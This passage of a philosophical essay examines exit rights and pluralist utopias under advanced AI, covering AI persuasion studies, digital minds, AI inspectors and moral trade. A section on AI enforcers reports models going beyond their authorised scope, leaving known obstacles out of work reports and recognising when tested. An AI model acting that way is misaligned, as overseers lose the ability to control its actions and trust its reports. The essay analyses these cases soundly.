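Agnes knew she wanted to leave her convent, and the hard part was getting her out. Advanced AI might help by making inspectors cheaper and less intrusive. It might also stop someone like Agnes from ever wanting to leave, in which case the inspectors would find nothing wrong. Most of this is conjecture because the necessary systems don't exist yet, but researchers have measured how well AI can change people's minds.

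### Persuading people to stay

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically took 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

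The human persuaders were debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and had good reason to try hard because they were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Who did the persuading | Average shift towards the position, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
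| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

Coaching had 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be chance. Limiting the AI's speed and message length made much more difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When held to the debaters' speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

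In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by 21p and professional fundraisers raised it by 7p.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers asked people about the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects on giving were no longer detectable either.

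One conversation is therefore unlikely to keep a monk in his monastery for life, but a monk with an AI adviser might have thousands. Nobody has measured what effect that would have. If the effect of a conversation fades at a constant rate, a fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months means a loss of about 17 percent a month. If the adviser added only 3 points each month, the total would level off at about 17 points, more than one conversation achieved at the start. This estimate could easily be too high, because people may get used to an adviser's arguments.

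Whoever controls the adviser could lower members' opinion of life elsewhere without having it lie, by choosing which facts it mentions. As in the earlier example of the commune, leaders could then take more from everyone without losing anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over humans in persuasion was larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points, against 5.4 among the better informed). Meliha, who has never heard of a place where women live differently, may therefore be especially vulnerable to such an adviser.

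The experiments paired strangers, though, and AI may have less of an advantage over someone a person already trusts. A letter from her sister might influence Agnes more than anything an AI adviser wrote. But a girl who had talked to the same adviser since she was six might trust it more than she trusts her sister.

The obvious remedy is to let members consult an adviser that their community doesn't control. Hope and Ludlow's rule that members must be able to check what their leaders tell them seems to require this. An abbess could reasonably object that an outside adviser might persuade her novices to leave the convent.

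### Members who never want to leave

MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) considers beings whose makers choose what they want, rather than people who already have desires and would have to be persuaded. He expects most new beings to be AI systems once AI reaches human level, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who chose his subjects' preferences would not need to watch them, because they would all sincerely support him. Ramsahoye's *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (2026) similarly imagines states that manufacture members with no desire to leave.

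A right to leave doesn't help members who were designed to be content. Their monastery could open its gates, give them an honest guide to every other community and pay for the journey, and still lose nobody, so it would pass Nozick's test of stability. Nozick kept such people out of his model by restricting what anyone could imagine, but real communities would face no such restriction. The monks in Bader's objection about brainwashing had wanted to be elsewhere, so their abbot overrode a wish. An abbot whose monks were designed to be content hasn't done so, because they never wanted anything else.

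Designing children to fit a colony differs from raising them to fit it, though a defender could say that all parents try to shape their children. Upbringing often fails, and the right to leave is useful partly because it does. When many of a colony's children move away, other people learn something about the colony, and its leaders have a reason to change it. If design worked perfectly, the children would not leave, and nobody would get that information.

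The common rules could forbid communities to create members who are unable to want to leave. To check compliance, the central authority might have some new members live elsewhere for a year and see whether any choose to stay. If all of a thousand members returned, their makers probably made them unable to want to leave, although they might have returned because their home was very good.

Adults might also redesign themselves. MacAskill's example is a religious believer who makes himself permanently certain that his faith is true. A monk might do this when he takes his vows. Hope and Ludlow would not let him sign away his right to leave, but he could keep that right and still make sure he will never use it. If he chose this freely, it is hard to say that anyone has wronged him. If the monastery admits only people who make the change, or his family would shun him for refusing, the choice is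 much less free, and he can't reconsider it later as an ordinary monk can.

### When the person leaving is software

A digital mind, meaning one that runs as software, couldn't leave a community by physically walking out. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could in principle be a person in the political sense, though they think no present system is one. They don't think such persons should simply receive human rights, because AI persons would differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time and in what they need to go on existing. These differences could matter a great deal for the right to leave.

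Suppose a digital monk, Bruno, runs on computers that belong to his monastery. The abbot can keep him from leaving without locking him up. He can pause Bruno before Bruno asks for help, and Bruno won't notice any time passing. He can also edit out Bruno's wish to leave, or restore a version of him from last week, before he had thought of leaving. Bruno therefore needs protection before he asks to go, including a way to contact people outside and a rule against pausing or editing him without his consent. Weekly calls from the authority might not be enough, because the abbot could have another program answer.

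If Bruno's request reaches someone outside, the monastery has to hand over all his data, unaltered. An outside registry could keep a digital fingerprint of him, a short code calculated from his data that changes whenever the data does. But his data also changes whenever he learns something, so the registry would need a new code every day. Even then, the codes couldn't reveal edits made before the registry first recorded him.

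The monastery might also want back what it gave him. A commune that trains a human doctor can't remove her medical knowledge when she leaves, but if the doctor is digital, her host could erase it. Erasing it would settle her debt in a sense, but it would leave her with no trade and a gap in her memory. It seems better to treat everything she has learned as hers and let the commune claim money instead.

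Bruno then needs computing power somewhere else. Without it he would stop running, perhaps for a century. A refuge with enough computers for 1,000 minds could take in 10,000 by running each at a tenth of normal speed. This is better than captivity, but they would fall steadily further behind everyone outside. A refuge that had to admit everyone would also be open to abuse, because one mind could copy itself into a million applicants overnight. If the refuge admitted only one copy of each mind, it would turn away copies who had never asked to be made.

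The copy left behind is a worse problem. Moving software usually means copying it and deleting the original. If the abbot doesn't delete the original, one Bruno wakes up in town and another wakes up in the monastery, remembering that he asked to leave. Deleting the Bruno in the monastery then looks like killing him. The abbot should therefore pause Bruno before the transfer and delete the original before either version runs again, provided Bruno has agreed.

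But seeing Bruno in town doesn't show whether the monastery kept a copy of him. To be as sure that he has left as they are when Agnes walks out, inspectors would have to search every computer and storage device the monastery could use, including any it had hidden elsewhere. The abbot could also threaten to mistreat the copy if the free Bruno talked about the monastery. An effective right to leave would probably require much more intrusive inspection for digital minds than for people with bodies.

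### Walls against ideas

The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, divides the design of a utopia into a garden (the life inside), a wall (how members deal with outsiders) and a world (the larger system around them). He pictures humans in one quarter of a city full of aliens, whom they have to trade with but can't simply trust. He thinks gardens differ too much for general advice, but very different utopias could use similar walls. For example, a convent and a commune could both pay outside experts only for results, without needing to understand or befriend them.

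Ramsahoye builds on this scheme with two variables. Cultural integrity is how well a community passes on its way of life to children and newcomers. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its boundary. Together they give four outcomes:

| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| High integrity | Meta-dystopian enclosure: distinct communities last, but people can't move between them | Meta-utopian uplift: distinct communities last, and people and ideas can move between them |
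| Low integrity | Cultural collapse: closed communities lose their cultures and can't create new ones | Monocultural takeover: one culture spreads and replaces the others |

A subsection by Aaron Aggarwal describes what he calls the symmetry problem. A community that fears a takeover can close its borders and filter what its members see and hear. But the same measures trap members, suppress dissent and prevent people from learning that they were wrong. A central authority might impose such defences, or they might spread by selection. If outside persuasion keeps improving, communities without filters may dissolve, leaving only closed ones. Aggarwal concludes that a good outcome depends on whether defences can be selective, and that this is an open empirical question.

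The table lists the good outcome as one of four options, but it may not be available if communities can keep their integrity only by closing themselves off. Permeability, though, combines several things that a community could control separately. A convent can turn away visitors and still let any nun leave. The conflict is mainly about information, because a nun can't make much use of her freedom to leave if she knows nothing about life outside. Even here, a convent could block uninvited messages from outsiders while letting nuns look up whatever they like.

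The persuasion experiments suggest another selective defence. Since AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed, a community might limit how fast anyone can send text to its members. This would let every argument through, and nobody would have to work out which messages came from AI. But the slowed AI still did as well as coached debating champions, and a limit on speed doesn't limit the number of conversations. A rich community could still assign each nun in the convent an AI that argues as well as a champion debater, all day for years.

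Ramsahoye would go further by containing cultures with strong universalist or expansionist tendencies. If defences against their influence proved too weak, the other communities would have to exclude them from the common system or even eliminate them. This policy would apply to Nozick's missionaries, who want everyone to join them but use only persuasion. Nozick could welcome missionaries because he assumed that people can listen to an argument and still reject it. Sufficiently persuasive AI would weaken that assumption, but a power to eliminate cultures for being too persuasive seems more dangerous than most missionaries.

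### Inspectors, negotiators and guardians

AI might also make enforcement less intrusive. Human inspectors looking for captives might notice forbidden books, but an AI inspector could in principle search every room, report only whether it had found a captive, and erase everything else it had recorded. The nuns would have to trust that it reported nothing more, and the authority would have to trust that the abbess hadn't tampered with it. Forethought raises the same difficulty for AI-enforced treaties, where each side has to verify what the other's military and police systems will do. MacAskill thinks such verification could become possible if researchers learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings.

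Cheap inspection doesn't prevent false accusations. In the earlier example, requiring three independent teams to agree reduced the false accusations from 495 to about one. Three copies of the same AI model would not be independent. If they always made the same mistakes, all 495 communities would still be falsely accused after the third visit. The authority would need AI inspectors from different developers, and even those might make similar mistakes if they had been trained on similar data.

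AI could also negotiate. Ramsahoye suggests a parliament of AI representatives that would each speak for one culture, mediate disputes and look for agreements. Suppose that cleaning up the tannery's pollution of the convent's stream would cost the town 50 a year, and that clean water is worth 80 a year to the convent. If the town has the right to use the stream, any payment from the convent between 50 and 80 makes both sides better off, with a total gain of 30. Lawyers costing 40 a year would wipe out that gain, but AI representatives costing 1 a year would leave 29 of it. If the convent has the right to clean water, the town has to pay for the cleaning. Cheaper negotiation helps in the first case, but it doesn't settle which side has the right.

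Bargaining works less well for Agnes. She has little to offer the abbess, and making her buy her freedom would reward the abbess for locking her up. The convent's representative would presumably take instructions from the abbess. Easier negotiation would also help communities agree to return each other's runaways, as Yarvin's companies might.

Finally, AI might protect the exit right for a very long time. Forethought describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution:

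1. It builds an AI system that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that system control over enforcement, or designs all military and police systems to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the system in several places.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions haven't drifted from their goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Keeping copies at separate sites would protect very well against accidents. If ten sites each had an independent 10 percent chance of being destroyed in a given year, all ten would be lost in the same year only about once in ten billion years. But a person with authority to change one copy may be able to change all ten, so the main danger would be the people in charge. The arrangement would also preserve the founders' mistakes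 along with their principles, which makes the lock-in paradox harder to escape.

Even a temporary enforcer might become permanent. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Human soldiers might refuse to help the government keep power, but AI soldiers it had designed to obey might not.

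### Whether the enforcer stays within its orders

All of this assumes that an AI enforcer carries out its mandate and does nothing more, which developers can't yet rely on. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

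There had been some progress before that. OpenAI's announcement of the earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and it shelved the next version weeks later. A good result for one version evidently doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, so an authority would have to test its enforcer again after every update.

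*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report on the November release. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This would be a serious fault in an inspector, because an AI that couldn't get into the convent's cellar might report that it had found no captives and not mention the cellar. OpenAI also found more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. Good test results are therefore less reassuring, since the model may behave differently on a real inspection.

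An AI enforcer that exceeded its orders on only one visit in a thousand would still do so about ten times a year if it visited 10,000 communities annually. That might be tolerable if it could only observe and report, leaving people to decide what to do next, but much less so if it could enter by force. For now, the case for AI in enforcement is strongest for searching records, translating, and passing on complaints, where people can check the work before anyone uses force.

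### Distance in space

If people settle other star systems, some communities may be out of anyone's reach. Ramsahoye expects distance to preserve variety in space as mountains and remote islands once did on Earth. MacAskill suggests in the Forethought essay that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so small communities there might have little to fear from an empire. He is speculating about weapons that nobody has built, but it is well-established physics that nothing can travel faster than light.

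The same distance protects an abbess who holds captives. The nearest star system is about 4.2 light-years away. If Agnes called for help from there, her message would take about 4.2 years to reach us, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 years to reach her. She would wait about 46 years, and the ship might then be unable to enter the star system. Her own journey here at that speed would also take 42 years, and she probably couldn't afford a ship. Bruno could travel faster because a transmitter could send his data at the speed of light, and he wouldn't experience the journey. But he would need someone to receive him at the other end, and the transmitter would probably belong to the monastery.

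Distance also makes the first division of territory very important. MacAskill points out that under a finders-keepers rule, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began could indefinitely keep what they took, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. People who later wanted to found a new community might then find that every nearby star already had an owner.

An authority trying to protect exit rights in space would therefore have to act before the settlers left, while it could still refuse to let them go. It might require every ship to carry an AI system that enforced the right to leave, and a reserve of computing power or spacecraft for anyone who wanted to leave. The AI system would have to run for centuries without supervision, in a community that might try to disable it. If it began to exceed its orders, news of the problem would take at least 4.2 years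 to reach Earth, and a correction would take as long to get back.

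## Whether pluralism makes more futures acceptable

Settlers in distant star systems would never have to agree about how to live. Whether they could all be content with dividing space this way depends on what they want from the whole future, including the parts they will never see.

A future is acceptable on a moral view if it breaches none of the view's veto conditions and reaches its threshold of value by containing enough of what the view counts as good. A monk might accept any future in which nobody closes monasteries by force and he has a good monastery to live in. A stricter monk might accept only a future in which most people pray.

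Pluralism helps the first monk because his way of life no longer has to prevail everywhere. A future with room for a monastery, a commune and a market town can be acceptable to him, the communard and the shopkeeper, though no uniform future would be acceptable to all three.

### Four groups and one world

Suppose four groups each have a 25 percent chance of imposing their ideal on the whole world. A uniform future is worth 1 to the group that imposes it and 0 to the other three. The groups could instead share the world, each taking a quarter of its resources.

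The monks and the shopkeepers each need only a tenth of the resources to have everything they want. The utilitarians want as many happy people as possible, so they value a future in proportion to the share of resources they control. The animal advocates think a future is worthless if anyone in it raises animals for meat, which the shopkeepers intend to do.

| Group | Expected value if one group wins | Value if all four share |
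|---|---|---|
| Monks | 0.25 | 1 |
| Shopkeepers | 0.25 | 1 |
| Utilitarians | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animal advocates | 0.25 | 0 |

The utilitarians' expected value is 0.25 with or without sharing, but whether sharing makes an acceptable future more likely depends on the least they would accept. If they would accept any future worth at least 0.2, sharing raises the chance of an acceptable future from 25 percent to 100 percent. If they would accept nothing below 0.5, sharing lowers it from 25 percent to zero. Pluralism can therefore make an acceptable future less likely for people with high thresholds.

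They may prefer to share anyway if fighting is destructive. If the contest destroyed a fifth of all resources, winning would be worth 0.8 to them, and a 25 percent chance of winning would be worth 0.2. But if they were strong enough to win 60 percent of the time, fighting would be worth 0.48, and they would want more than a quarter of the resources in return for not fighting. Peace might then require giving the strongest group the largest share, whether or not it deserves one.

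The animal advocates lose the most because a single butcher ruins the future for them. If they cared instead about how many animals people raised for meat, they would have less reason to fight, because a one-in-four chance of butchers everywhere means as many animals raised for meat, on average, as having butchers in a quarter of the world for certain.

The common rules could instead forbid raising animals for meat. If the shopkeepers can run a good town without butchers, they lose little and the animal advocates can accept the result. If butchers are essential to the town they want, the shopkeepers will object instead of the animal advocates.

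Views that condemn what happens elsewhere are common. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) lists moral perspectives from which today's world is already in a catastrophe. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists to the loss of species, and socialists to extreme inequality. Giving these groups their own communities wouldn't answer any of these complaints. But most people who hold such views live peacefully in a world they condemn, so they may not reject a whole future because it contains something they condemn. Those who would use force to end a practice everywhere are imperialists in Nozick's sense.

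### How a pleasant future could fall short

"No Easy Eutopia", an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, raises a problem about the threshold of value by arguing that a future could be free, rich and peaceful and still achieve only a small part of what was possible.

The essay gives human extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. It values other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two. A future exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of a best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction has a value of 0.3. This compares how good the prospects are, and doesn't mean that anyone should take the gamble. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great", and one worth more than 0.9 is a eutopia, or near-best future. An easygoing view puts a wide range of futures near the top of this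 scale, while a fussy view puts only a narrow range there.

The essay's example of an easygoing view is "easygoing liberalism", which holds that material abundance and individual freedom are enough for a mostly-great future. Its adherents would be happy with what the essay calls common-sense utopia, which is about as good as anyone could expect an archipelago to be. In it, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy. They may do nearly anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, and hardly any animals or artificial minds suffer.

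But MacAskill and Moorhouse list ways in which it might still go badly wrong:

- People might own digital minds as they now own software. Even if these minds didn't suffer, their lives might be much worse than they could have been. If they had votes, they might multiply until they controlled everything, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks that human values have special importance.
- The population might be the wrong size. If the value of a population is the total wellbeing in it, a small future misses nearly everything. If a life adds value only when its wellbeing is above some level, a vast number of happy but very short lives could be worse than none.
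- People might pursue the wrong kind of wellbeing. If only pleasure matters, lives full of striving and friendship waste resources that could have supported more bliss. If knowledge and friendship matter too, a world of blissful machines has hardly anything in it.
- People might divide space badly. Equal shares could go to people who squander them, and some environmentalists would want nobody to settle most of it at all.

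A world of many communities deals with some of these problems better than others. One community can pursue pleasure and another knowledge. But the common rules have to settle who gets which part of space and whether anyone may own a digital mind, which also determines whether such a mind can leave. Pluralism can also cause one of the problems on the essay's longer list. If people in some communities live short, natural lives while people in others live far longer with enhanced bodies, the inequality may itself be bad.

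Nozick's filter doesn't reliably remove these faults either, because it depends on people leaving communities they dislike. The residents of a future that is too small may like it very much, and the people who might have existed can't leave or complain.

### When one fault spoils the rest

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that doing badly on one lowers the value of all the others. Suppose there are five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and a future scores 0.8 on each. Its value is then

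0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

which is well short of mostly great. A future with four perfect scores and one score of 0.1 is worth only 0.1. If each of the five scores is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average score is 0.5, but the average value of the product is 1/32, or about 0.03.

The essay compares this to a person who has money, friends and good physical health but suffers from severe depression. That person's wellbeing may be much closer to average than to that of someone with the same advantages but no depression.

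A variety of communities may not by itself raise the expected value of the future. Suppose there are five yes-or-no questions about how to live, and a way of life has value only if it gets all five right. A uniform world that guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of achieving the full possible value. An archipelago of 32 equal communities can try every combination of answers, so one community is certain to be right, but that community has only 1/32 of the resources. The expected value is therefore the same. The archipelago does better only if people elsewhere recognise the successful community and join or copy it. If the common rules settle one of the five questions wrongly, all 32 communities fail.

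Multiplying the scores is an assumption, though. If we averaged them instead, the future with five scores of 0.8 would be worth 0.8. The example of depression makes multiplication plausible for one person's life, but a future contains many lives, and it isn't obvious that one bad community reduces the value of the good ones. Someone who finds common-sense utopia nearly ideal could reasonably doubt the model before changing their mind.

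MacAskill and Moorhouse have another argument, based on how value grows with resources, that doesn't depend on the product. If value grows in proportion to resources, without limit, then an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Achieving all of it would require putting the other galaxies to the best possible use too, and most uses are probably far worse than the best one.

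If value has an upper limit, common-sense utopia can come close to it, but much then depends on how we count bad things. Suppose we count good and bad separately, each with a similar limit, and common-sense utopia around one star already gets at least halfway to the limit for good. If a civilisation spreads over 10²² stars and only one part in 10²² of it is bad, it still contains a whole star system's worth of bad, which is enough to keep the future from being mostly great.

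If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the view is easygoing. But it also has the strange consequence that if a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced some larger number of happy ones, adding one pleasant star system would turn this worthless future into a mostly-great one. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong.

This conclusion is about which moral theories are plausible, whereas acceptability depends on the views people actually hold. Few people have an opinion about how to use distant galaxies, and the authors doubt that numbers like these could represent most people's present values. So a future could be acceptable to nearly everyone and still miss nearly all the value possible under a fussy theory. People who think such a theory may be true have reason to regret this, even if nobody else does.

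It is less clear what someone should do if they are unsure which theory is true. In the essay's example, a person gives equal credence to three theories. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one and 0.8 on the other two, so its average value is about 0.53. Averaging therefore ranks it slightly above a gamble with a 50 percent chance of a best feasible future and a 50 percent chance of extinction.

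But the average depends on assuming that the gap between extinction and a best feasible future is equally large on all three theories. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it should usually count as larger on the theory without limits. They compare a cautious option, with a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, to a bold one, with a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. Some ways of putting the theories on a common scale favour the cautious option, while another strongly favours the bold one. Moral uncertainty therefore doesn't automatically favour a safe, plural future.

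### Trading with people who want something else

The next essay in the series, "Convergence and Compromise", asks whether people could reach a near-best future even if very few possible futures would qualify. The essay considers it unlikely that everyone will come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. It sees more hope in a minority finding the correct view and trading with everyone else.

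Moral trade is an exchange that makes the world better by each participant's moral standards. In the essay's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people with ordinary moral views could build a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to utilitarians. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, even if one was much smaller than the other.

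The four groups in the earlier example could do something similar. The monks and the shopkeepers each have 0.25 of the resources and need only 0.1. If they gave the rest to the utilitarians, the utilitarians would have 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.55, which meets even the demanding threshold of 0.5. The monks wouldn't want more resources in return, but they might want some of them sooner, or land near an old place of pilgrimage. According to the essay, different preferences about time, place and risk should leave room for trade even in a very advanced society.

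Groups can also sometimes satisfy two ideals with the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. This works only if the ideals can be combined. Two religions that want the whole world to worship different gods agree that worship is important, but they may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. If four groups each started with a quarter of the resources and wanted as much as possible for incompatible purposes, trade would leave each with about a quarter.

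The animal advocates could try paying the shopkeepers to close their butchers' shops. This might work with one town, but if there are a hundred, each has a reason to wait, because the advocates gain nothing until the last butcher closes. The last town could demand everything they had left, so a veto makes people easy to exploit as well as willing to pay a great deal.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who bargain now might be content with goods they can only use so much of, such as comfortable homes. Once they are extremely rich, their remaining wants may be ones with no natural limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. This favours early agreements. But people who divide the universe early will not have thought much about what to do with it, and the division may be hard to undo.

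Someone who can't combine their ideal with anyone else's might decide to seek power instead. The essay replies that a person who starts with a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold still controls only a ten-millionth. Such a person can probably do more good by acting as though many different minds could agree on what is valuable, since in that case even a small improvement to the shared future is worth a lot. This argument is good for an ordinary person but weaker for a government that already has a tenth of the world's power.

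### Paretopia

The engineer Eric Drexler makes a related case for cooperation under the name Paretopia. As Forethought summarises it, AI could create so much abundance that everyone gets vastly more of what they want by working together. For most people, securing that abundance matters much more than getting a larger share of it.

Suppose cooperation would multiply everyone's resources by 1,000, but a community could try to double its share by force, at the risk of leaving everyone with only what they have now. If the community values each doubling of its resources equally, cooperation is worth about 10 doublings and successful force would add one more. Using force is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 9 percent. A community that values resources in proportion to their amount would accept a risk of about 50 percent.

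Abundance therefore gives the monks a good reason to keep the peace, but gives the utilitarians a much weaker one. It also does little to help the animal advocates, since richer shopkeepers may buy more meat.

People can gain from trade and still end up with very unequal shares. In an online discussion of Forethought's essay on viatopia, the philosopher Toby Ord objected to an economic argument that markets might produce the best future without anyone having to plan it. He said that markets without failures guarantee only efficiency, and a world with one very rich person and billions of poor ones can be efficient. People may first have to redistribute a great deal to reach a good outcome. Likewise, an archipelago's communities could trade without market failures and still leave a convent with nothing if it started with nothing to trade.

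### Threats and suffering

Groups that can bargain can also make threats. In an example from "Convergence and Compromise", Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he pays her. Whether or not Bob pays, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

A right to leave offers little protection against this. A community could create animals or digital minds to use as hostages without invading anyone or stopping any citizen from leaving. The central authority would have to protect these beings directly and inspect communities to enforce that protection.

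Threats are hard to forbid because they can look the same as moral trade from outside. Suppose a town announces that it will open a slaughterhouse unless animal advocates pay it not to. Taking the money is moral trade if the town was going to open one anyway, but extortion if it thought of the slaughterhouse only to get the money. A court would have to work out what the town would have done if nobody had been willing to pay. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that existing laws against blackmail and threats don't exclude every threat that could destroy value.

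How much threats matter depends on how heavily one weighs suffering. Suppose people spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out threats and use the other 99 percent well. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bad counts 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. Even threats that nobody carries out do damage, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of what they have to people who make them.

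The essay's estimates of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future differ greatly from one kind of view to another:

| How the view measures value | If people carry out some threats | If people can prevent such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit; subtracts bad from good and doesn't weigh bad very heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit; subtracts bad from good but weighs bad heavily | Unlikely | More hopeful |
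| Upper limit; counts good and bad separately | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| No upper limit; doesn't weigh bad heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless its ideal combines well with others | Still unlikely |
| No upper limit; weighs bad heavily | Unlikely | Still unlikely |

The last column seems too optimistic for people who count good and bad separately. Communities may keep cruel practices because they like them, without threatening anyone. By the estimate in "No Easy Eutopia", one part in 10²² could be enough to spoil the future on their view. To prevent this through trade, others would have to buy out practically every cruel community, including those that held out for a higher price. The alternative is a common rule against cruelty with inspectors everywhere, which would take away much of the local freedom that made the archipelago attractive to people with other views.

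MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up a lot. They also recommend setting aside a small share of resources, like the monks' tenth, for views that are easy to satisfy, since this could give many people a near-best future by their own standards. This seems sensible even if the monks are wrong about what matters, because including them takes so few resources.

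### A stage on the way

So far the test for an archipelago has been whether it is good enough to last. To count as a viatopia, MacAskill's term for a waystation, it would instead have to lead to something better. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who should climb to higher ground before choosing a route. Planning an ideal society now would be like guessing the route. Dealing only with the most urgent problems, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", would be like looking for water without asking where to go.

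Forethought defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. If, on some view, an archipelago is worth 0.4 of the best feasible future and will stay as it is forever, it isn't a viatopia. If it has a 60 percent chance of leading to a future worth 0.9, and otherwise stays at 0.4, its expected value is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.7, which makes it a viatopia. Nozick's meta-utopia could therefore qualify, but only if the communities' experiments were likely enough to lead to a much better future. Contented communities that never changed might meet Nozick's standard without being a viatopia.

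The definition also includes some societies with a high risk of extinction. One with a 55 percent chance of a best feasible future and a 45 percent chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.55, so it passes. Many people would reject any society with that much risk. MacAskill does list a very low risk of catastrophe among the things a viatopia might need. For people who reject numerical comparisons of value, he suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. That version fits the acceptability test better, because it excludes any society with a large enough chance of disaster, whatever its other prospects.

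He also borrows Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things people want whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include wealth, scientific knowledge, and the ability to trade and avoid war. A viatopia should also keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. An archipelago is well suited to keeping options open, but it can't ensure that people will reflect on their values.

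In a 2026 interview for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia was slightly vacuous, since it says little more than that we should get into a position from which we can reach a good future. MacAskill conceded that it was "not the most substantive thing" and said he meant it as a framework for organising our thinking. David Mathers, a commenter on Forethought's essay, asked why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. One answer is that we can sometimes tell that a choice would be hard to reverse even when we don't know which choice is best. Mathers also noted that the essay didn't mention concentrated power. "Convergence and Compromise" discusses it as an obstacle to trade, because if only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct view.

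The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a more serious objection in the same discussion. A viatopia is supposed to let better arguments win, but people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks the vast majority of people lack both the raw mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI may make this worse or not help enough. In his view, we would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, with a result so convincing that everyone came to accept it. He adds that moral views are partly a way of competing for status, which people don't like to admit because doing so lowers their status.

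An archipelago could let each community reflect in its own way, without everyone first having to agree on a method. But separate reflection may drive communities further apart. "Convergence and Compromise" compares it to people who start at the same place and wander at random. The average distance between two of them grows with the square root of time, so after wandering a hundred times as long they are ten times as far apart. Reflection isn't random, and good arguments might bring people back together, but Wei Dai argues that we don't know how to make that happen.

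Nozick's communities could tolerate such disagreement, because none of them has to convince the others. The disagreement is a bigger problem for a viatopia if we accept a fussy view, on which most resources eventually have to go to something close to the best use. A community that found that use would still have to persuade the others or trade with them, and they might sincerely believe it had reasoned badly.
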